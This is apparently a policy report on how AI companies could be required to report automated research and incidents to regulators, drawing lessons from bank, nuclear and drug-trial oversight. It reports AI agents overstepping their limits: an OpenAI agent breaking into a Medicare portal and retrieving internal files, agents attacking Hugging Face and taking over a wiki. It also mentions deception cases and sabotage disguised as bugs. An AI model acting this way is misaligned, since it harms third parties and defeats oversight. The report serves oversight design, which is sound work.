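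Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, one of the task force's committees will develop ways for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Under a system built on that list, companies would report that an agent had interfered with someone else's computers, but not that agents had taken over most of their research, unless officials read "other issues" very broadly.

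| Design | What officials would learn about automated research | Who would have to report it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Computing power used for autonomous work, state of human review, material changes | Developers above both a compute and a spending threshold | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Companies' estimates of unreviewed AI work, and their methods; results of CAISI's own tests | Nobody; companies choose whether to join the tests | Probably around each round of testing |
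| Institute for Progress report | Whatever companies publish, plus mandatory disclosures about risk and incidents | Nobody, for the automation figures | Not set |
| September 2026 paper | Division of R&D spending, extent of automation, pace of progress, oversight, incidents | Mainly companies with the best AI research systems | Not set |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI's measurements of self-improvement | Unclear | Unclear |
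| Anthropic draft bill | Nothing, in the provisions reported so far | Nobody, in the provisions reported so far | Not applicable |
| White House accord | Probably incidents only | Nobody; the commitments are voluntary | The task force is working on this |

Only ARI's plan would reliably give an official two consecutive quarters of figures from a company that would prefer not to file.

### Objections

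The objection that **the reports would cost too much** has some force for the smallest covered companies, though a higher spending threshold would largely answer it. ARI's filings would certainly take longer than the 83 hours a quarter that BIS's estimate implied for each company. If a company needed ten full-time staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would spend $5 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of what Larkmoor spends on AI R&D, but 5% of the training budget of a company that only just passes ARI's $100 million threshold.

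Companies might also have to file both federal and state reports. Under ARI's plan, a federal filing would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A federal automation report might not count as a summary of catastrophic risk, so California could still require a separate summary.

The government would have costs too. A small team could read the filings, since six companies reporting quarterly would send only 24 a year. But checking them against computing records would take skilled engineers, and Fist and colleagues already want at least $84 million a year for CAISI's wider work.

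**A stronger objection is that nobody knows what to measure yet.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that the extent and effects of automation remain uncertain and that existing data may not reflect how companies use AI. In August 2026 the public evidence was still mixed. Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a faster trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A law that required the wrong measure could reassure officials with a number that meant little, like the falling share of computing power in the example above.

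ARI proposes putting only the broad categories in the law and leaving the measurements to rules that the regulator can change. That helps, but when a measure changes, the new figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The rules could require companies to report both the old and new measures for a year so that officials could compare them.

Waiting for better measures also has drawbacks, because the data needed to develop them are mostly inside the companies and a baseline not recorded in 2026 will be hard to reconstruct in 2028. It would be better to start with several crude figures, require companies to explain their methods, and drop the figures that prove useless.

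**Voluntary schemes miss the companies that matter most**, because a company with alarming figures has the strongest reason to keep them private. If five companies each reported that AI leads 25% of their research, and a sixth, where the true figure was 70%, stayed out, officials would see an average of 25% instead of 32.5% and, worse, would know nothing about the company they most needed to watch.

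Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that such schemes could start without waiting for Congress, which is a good point. They can also reply that a company's silence is a warning, but silence is hard to interpret because a company might decline out of ordinary commercial caution. The deposit that Kolt and colleagues proposed would make leaving more expensive but would not affect a company that never joined. Voluntary reporting makes sense as a way to test the forms and definitions, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to report.

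**A government could misuse the figures.** Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on the pace of research could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Reports would show such a government which companies were ahead. The risk is plausible, since ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. ARI's safeguards are statutory limits on what agencies can do and court review of emergency orders. These would restrain formal orders, but they might not stop an official from quietly pressuring a company after reading its filing.

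### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. The last reported step for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is its introduction in August. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also seem not to have advanced past introduction.

The FRONTIER Act looked more likely to advance. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push an AI bill through between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. The candidates were the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating but seemed far from agreeing on.

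ARI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft apparently had no sponsor in Congress. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Clayton's recommendations could therefore arrive while the next Congress is still deciding which bills to take up.

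## How banks, nuclear plants and drug makers report to their regulators

Banks, nuclear plants and makers of experimental drugs already report to specialist federal regulators, who see a good deal that the public can't. Designers of a system for AI research can see from these industries how confidential reporting works in practice. ARI's blueprint takes its timetable from stock-market reporting, but listed companies write those reports mainly for investors. Bank and nuclear reporting have both failed in ways that matter for AI. Supervisors knew about a dangerous bank but acted too late, and a nuclear operator misled its regulator.

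### Banks

Every insured US bank files a "call report" each quarter, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. This standard form covers the bank's loans, deposits, securities, income and capital. A senior officer signs it, and federal agencies publish nearly all of it, so anyone can compare two banks line by line.

Examiners then inspect the bank, rate it and write to its directors about anything that needs fixing. These ratings and letters are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the regulator. A bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one. The usual justification is that news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money.

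The largest banks have resident examiners, who work on one bank full time, often from an office inside it. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each bank it supervises that has at least $100 billion in assets. Between examinations, the team meets the bank's managers and reads their internal risk reports. When it finds a problem, it issues a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. If the bank doesn't fix it, the Fed can lower the bank's rating and then move to an enforcement agreement or a formal order.

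ARI's plan for AI companies is almost the reverse. It would keep figures secret and publish summaries about oversight. The difference makes sense because a bank's balance sheet reveals few trade secrets.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money with it, mostly in accounts above the limit for deposit insurance. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California closed the bank the next day.

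Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The dates in the review show that supervisors were slow to act on the problems they found.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in how SVB planned for a shortage of cash | Issued six findings and left its satisfactory rating in place |
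| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management programme, with weaknesses in the board and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses, still unresolved | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | "Significant safety and soundness risks", in a staff briefing to the Fed's Board | Continued to draft an enforcement agreement |
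| March 2023 | A run on the bank | Had still not delivered the agreement, after more than seven months of work |

In November 2021, Federal Reserve staff doubted that they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating they had given SVB Financial Group only that July. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says the supervisory team then considered downgrading the bank's governance, and Board staff let it postpone the rating to gather enough support for the downgrade. The downgrade came nine months later, a longer period than the six months over which Anthropic reported a jump in automation.

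More reporting would have done little to help, because SVB's own tests already showed the danger. In April 2022 the bank projected a $35 billion funding gap in a 30-day crisis, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. From July it repeatedly failed its internal cash tests. Managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less conservative assumptions that hid some of the risk. The bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational". The Fed concluded in its review that the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding.

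Supervisors also spread their attention widely. Of the 31 open findings that the Federal Reserve lists, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only seven concerned cash or interest rates. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports a stronger claim by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, that none of the 54 findings since 2019 addressed SVB's core financial risks. The seven findings on the Fed's list seem to contradict her, but they dealt with plans, limits and models, and none simply told SVB to hold fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by writing to Larkmoor about gaps in its review logs while overlooking the sharp fall in expert review of its training pipeline.

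When SVB passed $100 billion in assets, the Fed replaced a team of about eight supervisors with one of 20, which inherited the satisfactory rating and needed months to make its own assessment. Supervisors had not prepared earlier, partly because policymakers didn't want them to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. Stricter rules then came in gradually, and SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. A fast-growing AI company could similarly cross a reporting threshold before officials had any earlier figures for comparison. Requiring a single baseline filing from companies that expect to cross the threshold within a year would help.

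People still dispute why the Fed was slow. In its 2023 review, the Fed partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, but said the effect on SVB was hard to judge. In September 2026, Bowman announced the preliminary findings of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed fear of acting without certainty and confusion over who could decide, and found that the 2018 changes were not to blame. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier pointed to Starling's connections with the official who ran Fed supervision when the rules were loosened.

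The Fed hasn't released the full outside review. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence about the cause. But both sides agree supervisors had the important information long before the bank failed and did too little with it.

The Fed's internal checks didn't catch the problem either. In 2022 Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest grade. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog points to passages in the 2023 review showing that officials had already diagnosed the same deference and slow consensus-building after the 2008 crisis.

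Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to push the Fed to act. Investors could see in SVB's published accounts that its long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's equity, but not that examiners considered its risk management ineffective. Even after SVB failed and the Fed released some of the confidential papers, Bowman argued that an outsider still lacked the full supervisory record and couldn't interview staff at length, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023).

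### Nuclear plants

A nuclear operator reports a serious event twice, first by telephone and then in writing. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets three deadlines for the call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC):

- **One hour** for a declared emergency, or for an emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence.
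- **Four hours** for events such as a shutdown that those specifications require, or any safety matter about which the operator plans a news release.
- **Eight hours** for events such as serious damage to a main safety barrier, or a major loss of the operator's ability to assess an emergency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that by 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, the agency had a duty officer available at all hours and a dedicated line to each plant. During a significant event, the operator must keep reporting any worsening of conditions and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

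A nuclear plant operator must call the NRC within eight hours of discovering that the plant had lost a safety function, even if nothing has overheated and nobody is hurt. For example, the operator must call if it finds that both pumps in an emergency cooling system would have failed had the plant needed them. If only one pump was faulty and the other could have done the job, the operator need not report it under this requirement.

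An operator must report when an emergency system starts up, unless this was part of a planned test. The operator must also report when emergency cooling should have started but didn't.

The written report is due within 60 days of discovery. Under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, it must explain what happened clearly enough for an expert who doesn't know the plant to understand. It must also give the cause of each failure, if known, how staff discovered it, which backup systems were available, what the operator will change, and whether anything similar has happened there before. It also names someone the NRC can call. If the event is unusually complex, the NRC can demand more information in writing.

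The NRC publishes these reports, so other operators can learn from them, but it withholds details that would help an attacker, such as how guards protect the site. Disclosing protected security information without permission can bring civil or criminal penalties. AI companies could similarly disclose that a monitor had failed without explaining how to get past it.

Resident inspectors work at each operating nuclear plant and don't have to rely on the operator's reports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the operator to provide them with office space and give them immediate access to the plant.

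The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed its reporting triggers with experience. Its *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) cut back reports on events with little or no importance for safety. The NRC has also included an immediate-notification duty in a newer set of rules for commercial plants (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*). An AI regulator would probably have to revise its triggers much sooner.

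### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how even this system can fail. In 2001, operators of other plants found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's thick steel lid. That August, the NRC asked operators about their past inspections and wanted the plants at greatest risk inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for spring 2002.

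In letters and meetings that autumn, FirstEnergy staff made earlier inspections sound more complete than they had been. Dried boric acid from leaking reactor water had hidden part of the lid. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. In March workers found that acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through the lid, leaving a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

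The duty to report damage within hours couldn't help while nobody had recognised the damage. Resident inspectors might have recognised it, because they had information about acid deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that they didn't know how serious these signs could be. The NRC's inspector general also concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. So the operator's false statements misled officials who already had some of the evidence and a reason to accept delay.

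Years later, in 2005, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest up to then. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million under a deal that deferred prosecution. Juries convicted an engineering manager and an engineer, who received probation and small fines, and acquitted a consultant.

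The two payments totaled about $33 million. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. For Larkmoor, $33 million is about four days of R&D spending, while a two-year ban on using its research agents might ruin it. The power to stop work is therefore a much stronger deterrent than a fine of this size, but it also gives companies more reason to lie. FirstEnergy's staff misled the NRC to avoid an early shutdown. An AI regulator that could stop work would need its own way to check what companies reported.

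### Drugs in clinical trials

An experimental drug is the closest match to an AI model in development. Its maker has good commercial reasons for secrecy, and neither the maker nor the regulator yet knows everything it can do. US rules take the maker, called the sponsor, through these steps:

1. The sponsor sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trial. It then generally waits 30 days before giving anyone the drug. The FDA can stop the trial before or after it starts by imposing a "clinical hold".
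2. Doctors running the trial immediately tell the sponsor about nearly every serious medical event, such as a death or a hospital stay, whether or not they think the drug caused it.
3. The sponsor decides whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, and whether the event was unexpected. "Unexpected" means that the sponsor's safety handbook for trial doctors doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form.
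4. If the event was serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, the sponsor reports it to the FDA and to all the doctors testing the drug under its supervision. It has 15 days, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.
5. Once a year, the sponsor also reports on the trial's progress, including patient numbers, deaths, the year's safety reports and plans for the next year.

In step 4, the seven-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies. A slow decision can therefore delay a 15-day report, even though the sponsor has a duty to review safety information promptly. New York's rule for AI incidents is a little better on this point, because its deadline can start running before the company makes a formal decision.

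Deciding what caused an event is often harder than meeting the reporting deadline. In 1993, five of 15 patients died after a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that turned out to damage the liver. Reviewers then reexamined earlier trials and found possible signs of the same poisoning. Doctors had attributed these signs to other causes, such as the patients' existing hepatitis, which also damages the liver. Engineers could similarly dismiss a model's sabotage as an ordinary bug, especially if they saw only one case.

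For this reason, sponsors must also report when a serious reaction becomes more common than the safety handbook suggests, if the increase matters medically. A similar rule would suit Larkmoor, because its heavier use of agents could explain nearly all of the rise in attempts to subvert its research. The company would have to report individual cases that were serious and unexpected, but the higher total would not by itself count as a new danger.

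Too many reports can also hide a danger. In 2010 the FDA tightened its definitions, partly because sponsors had been reporting single events that were probably due to the patient's disease and gave little information about the drug. The NRC had cut its reporting requirements for a similar reason ten years earlier.

The sponsor of a drug trial must normally tell the FDA and get approval from an ethics board before raising the dose beyond the approved plan or making another change that significantly affects patients' safety. It can act without waiting only to remove an immediate danger to patients.

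The FDA keeps nearly all of this secret. If the sponsor hasn't acknowledged that it is testing a drug, the FDA won't confirm that the application exists. Public trial registries now reveal many trials, however, and the FDA releases much more once it approves a drug. A patient who took an experimental drug can ask for any safety report about its use in their own case. People affected by an AI company's internal agents have no comparable right, though Hugging Face would have had a good claim to one.

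### What AI rules could borrow

The most useful idea from nuclear regulation is to require a report when a company loses a safeguard, even if no harm has occurred. Suppose Larkmoor's monitoring system goes down for six hours while agents edit the training pipeline. Under a nuclear-style rule, Larkmoor would call the regulator that day and later explain what the agents did during the outage. It wouldn't have to call if people were still reviewing every change before it took effect, because that review would be a backup, like a second working pump at a nuclear plant. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the failure causes no injury and involves no deception by the model.

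The exception for planned tests would also apply to AI research. If researchers tempt an agent to misbehave as part of a test and it does, the company need not report it, since the test was meant to find that out. If the agent leaves the test and breaks into another company's computers, the company running the test should report it, because that was not part of the plan.

Separating the initial notice from the full report would also make it practical to set a deadline for complex cases, which OpenAI's voluntary framework does not do. A company could report within hours that its agents had attacked someone, then take 60 days to work out why.

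AI rules could borrow from drug regulation the duty to notify the regulator before making a risky change. If Larkmoor planned to let agents alter the training pipeline without expert review, it would have to tell the regulator first. Officials could then ask questions while the old safeguards were still in place, instead of learning of the change from the next quarterly report. The duty could apply only to a few listed changes, such as removing human approval or giving agents access to a new kind of system, because announcing every experiment would make research very slow.

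The SVB case suggests that regulators need deadlines too. Bowman has called for "a clear path from information to judgment and from judgment to action", and the Fed now requires monthly reports that let examiners take concerns straight to senior supervisors. The FDA's 30-day wait is stricter, because a trial can normally go ahead if the agency doesn't object in time. For AI, the law could require a named official to answer each material-change filing in writing within two weeks, even if only to say that no action was needed. This would prevent nine-month delays, though the official might still make the wrong decision.

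### Where the comparison breaks down

After decades of argument, banks and their regulators have detailed definitions of what counts as capital. Nobody has yet defined the share of research that AI carries out in that way. Even settled measures can mislead. A standard measure of stable funding made Silicon Valley Bank look safe because it counted the bank's large uninsured deposits as dependable. Banks can also miscalculate them. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Citigroup had understated the riskiness of its assets at a European unit by about $35 billion (*Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades*, The Business Times). Citigroup confirmed an error in its capital modelling but not that figure. If one of the world's most closely supervised banks can get a well-defined number wrong, the first AI filings will contain plenty of errors, many of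 them unintentional.

The regulators in these industries also have experienced staff, which an AI office would need years to assemble. The Fed assigned 20 people to SVB alone, and that wasn't enough. A government can lose such staff faster than it hires them. According to people quoted in Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, supervisors have recently sidelined some bank examiners after banks complained about them to Bowman, who has also cut staff. An AI regulator that depended on a handful of engineers would be even easier to weaken.

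A bank or a nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, and a sponsor can't legally continue a drug trial that the FDA has put on hold. Their regulators can ask difficult questions because they can stop the work. In the United States an AI company needs no licence to do research, so officials could learn of a serious problem from a filing and have no power to stop the research. They could warn other agencies or ask Congress for new powers, but the company could carry on in the meantime.

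Banks, nuclear plants and drug makers all change more slowly than AI companies. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, and a drug's sponsor can't quietly replace it with a stronger one halfway through a trial. Silicon Valley Bank took two years to triple in size, and even that was too fast for the Fed's supervisors to keep up with. AI companies change their research models every few months, so a 60-day investigation might finish after the model at fault had been retired. The findings could still apply to its successor, particularly if the old model had helped to train it.

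Outsiders also keep many of the records that regulators use to check a drug company or a bank. Hospitals hold patients' medical files, and a bank's customers and trading partners keep their own records of their transactions with it. An AI company usually owns every log of what its research agents did, and the agents may have written some of those logs. This may be the hardest difference to overcome, because even with more staff and stronger legal powers, officials would still be checking a company's claims against its own records.

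| Filing | Trigger | Deadline | Who reads it | What is public | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank call report | End of each quarter | Usually 30 days | Bank regulators, investors, anyone else | Nearly all of it | Examiners compare it with the bank's records |
| Bank's internal risk reports | Continuous supervision of a large bank | Regular meetings and requests | The bank's supervisory team | Almost nothing unless the regulator releases it | Examinations and comparison with similar banks |
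| Nuclear telephone notification | Emergency or loss of a safety function | One, four or eight hours | NRC duty officer | Most notices, without protected security details | Resident inspectors at the plant |
| Nuclear written report | Listed safety event | 60 days from discovery | NRC staff and other operators | Nearly all of it, without protected security details | Inspections and written requests for more information |
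| Drug safety report | Serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | 15 days, or seven if fatal or life-threatening | FDA and the doctors testing the drug | Usually nothing while the drug is under investigation | FDA inspections, including comparison with patients' medical files |
| Drug annual report | Anniversary of the date the trial application took effect | 60 days | FDA | Usually nothing while the drug is under investigation | FDA review and inspections |

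## How often to report when research speeds up

Most American schemes for AI companies call for a report every three months, the same interval banks use. A bank's loans and deposits usually change little in a quarter, yet the Federal Reserve still fell behind at Silicon Valley Bank. Whether a quarter is short enough for an AI company depends on how fast its research is changing and how long each filing takes to arrive.

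### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a company reports on periods of T days and files each report L days after the period ends. Officials learn of a change at the very start of a period T + L days later, which is the longest possible delay. If a change is equally likely on any day, the average delay is T/2 + L. With quarterly reports (T = 91) and the 30 days banks usually get to file (L = 30), the longest delay is 121 days and the average is about 76.

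If the quantity in the report doubles every d days, then before the longest delay ends it grows by a factor of

2^((T + L)/d)

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, stated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. If a company's last filing was about four months old, an official relying on it might think that the company's models could manage one-day tasks when they could already manage two-day tasks. Officials could allow for an error of that size.

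If each doubling took a tenth of the time, 12.2 days, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(121/12.2), or about 970. By the time officials learned that models were limited to one-day tasks on the closing date, the models could be doing projects that take a person about four years of work.

Nobody has observed anything like this faster case, but it has some basis. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could speed up progress tenfold if nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and the 121-day delay would cover more than three years' worth. But the length of tasks might not increase as fast as overall progress.

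The filing lag matters more as the doubling time shrinks. If officials will accept a picture that is out of date by at most a factor of two, the reporting interval plus the filing lag (T + L) can't be longer than the doubling time (d).

| Doubling time (d) | Longest workable period with a 30-day lag | Longest workable period with a 5-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 92 days | 117 days |
| 61 days | 31 days | 56 days |
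| 30 days | None | 25 days |
| 12 days | None | 7 days |

At the pace Anthropic described, quarterly reports with a 30-day lag are only just timely enough. If the pace doubled, companies would have to report monthly, or every eight weeks with a shorter lag. For figures that a company's computers already record, such as computing hours, shortening the lag is probably less work than reporting more often, because it adds no filings.

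Averaging makes reported figures even more out of date. If a quantity doubles every 122 days, its average over a quarter is about 22% below its value on the last day. The rules could require the last day's value instead, but a company might then adjust its activity to make that day's figures look better.

### Anthropic's rise on two calendars

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March, which would make it slightly steeper. Suppose Anthropic had been filing quarterly reports for quarters ending in February, May and August, with each report due 30 days after the quarter ended.

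The 30 March filing would have put the share at under 1%. The 30 June filing would have given the figure for May, which Anthropic hasn't published. The 26% figure would have reached officials on 30 September, 13 days after Anthropic published it voluntarily. Quarterly reports would therefore have helped in this case only if the share had already risen a good deal by May, which would have given officials a warning eleven weeks before the public. If nearly all of the rise came in the summer, they would have had no warning.

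With annual reports that closed in February, officials would have had only the "under 1%" figure until 30 March 2027. The report filed then would have given the share for February 2027, so no report would have included the August figure.

The same numbers show a limit of the formula. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months means the share doubled every 39 days or less on average, much faster than task length did. But the share can't double twice more without passing 100%. Its growth will always seem to slow as it nears 100%, even if the research itself is speeding up. The reports therefore also need measures with no upper limit, such as the total computing power that research agents use.

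### When the clock starts

An event-triggered report can arrive within days, but its deadline usually runs from when the company discovers the event. A breach of an Australian government website shows how long discovery can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November 2026. The dates are in Australian time.

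- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
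- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the agent couldn't find the figures, it got past the public part of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

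OpenAI told the government about the breach 83 days after the access. It didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and spent at least 29 more on what it called "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, a delay that only the government could have shortened.

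A deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI sent its email. The last column of the table shows when a report would have been due if the event had qualified and the clock had started on 12 August.

| Scheme | Routine report | Event report | What starts the clock | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Every quarter | Four business days, for a material change in automation | Discovery of the change, or the change itself | 18 August |
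| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days | After a significant change, with no number of days | The change | Not set |
| California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovery | 27 August |
| New York, from 2027 | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | 72 hours | A finding, or good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 15 August |
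| EU Code of Practice | When a model goes on the market | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Awareness | 17 August for a breach |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | None | Six or 12 business days, or no deadline for complex cases | Unclear | 20 August, 28 August or none |

The EU deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which notes that OpenAI has signed the Code. California's and New York's definitions would probably have excluded the Medicare breach, since it caused no injuries or large losses. Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, the government would have heard about the breach 57 days after the access.

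The entry for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives two starting points for the four-day deadline because the blueprint's text counts from the discovery of a change, while its table of filings counts from the change itself. Discovery is the fairer starting point, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. If the four days had started with the break-in, OpenAI's deadline would have passed about seven weeks before the company found anything.

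But a discovery clock also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI began its review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and without that attack it might not have found the Medicare breach for much longer. A law could require companies to search their agents' logs on a fixed schedule. If OpenAI had been required to search every two weeks and report within 72 hours, the government would have learned of the breach within 17 days, provided the search found it. Live monitoring could shorten that delay further. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff immediately, though nobody outside the company appears to have tested that claim.

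The extra weeks of checking didn't produce a settled account either. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. IT-Online's report of OpenAI's later account lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This supports a short first notice followed by corrections. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a parliamentary hearing in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He added that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

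On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, and it may now legislate. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the recommendations include deadlines for reporting breaches and other harms, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian account, says only that the government agreed to consider mandatory notification. The government hasn't said how many days companies would have to report.

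### Who decides that an event matters

In nearly every scheme, the company is the first to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had told nobody about the German wiki its agents took over partly because the episode resembled behaviour it had already reported. That is a poor reason not to report, because if the same misconduct keeps happening, the earlier fix has probably failed, and a regulator would want to know.

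Companies can also delay disclosure until they have several cases to publish together. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for the misalignment cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. They include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which were 114, 69 and 38 days before publication. OpenAI has since said it will publish cases sooner and won't always wait until it has fixed the problem.

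On 18 September a member of the minister's staff, who had read about OpenAI's framework in the news, asked whether the Medicare breach fell under the six-day or the twelve-day deadline. The breach would probably have had no deadline, because the framework's slowest track is meant particularly for complex cases that involve third parties, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

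Officials also find materiality hard to judge. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. Days later the prime minister told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". Both judgements make sense, because the agent did little damage but had broken into a government service on its own initiative, which no AI system had done in Australia before. A test based only on harm would miss cases like this, so the rules should also cover the first case of a new kind of behaviour.

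Changes in automation are even harder to cover, because there may be no event to trigger a report. Charnock and colleagues build on an idea from Delaney and colleagues' guide to risk reporting, under which a company files a new report whenever something invalidates its last safety case. They would also require a report for any new use of AI on sensitive research tasks, even if the company thinks its old safety case still covers it. This is clearer than "material", but the company would still be judging its own argument. A numerical trigger would leave less room for judgment. If Larkmoor had been required to file whenever expert review of training-pipeline changes dropped below 75%, it would have had to report partway through the quarter, when review fell from 88% to 54%.

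### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest improvement is to require reports both on fixed dates and after significant changes. Charnock and colleagues propose one every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever is sooner. The fixed dates catch gradual change and whatever the company failed to notice, and the change reports catch sudden jumps. But if each change report restarted the 90 days, a company could put off its full report for years by filing narrow ones, so a change report should not move the fixed dates.

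Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company makes an inventory of its internal models. If a system is largely unchanged, they would let the company's quarterly report mostly reaffirm the last one. That saves work, though officials may stop reading reports that usually contain nothing new. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies could rush change reports if they have to file them often.

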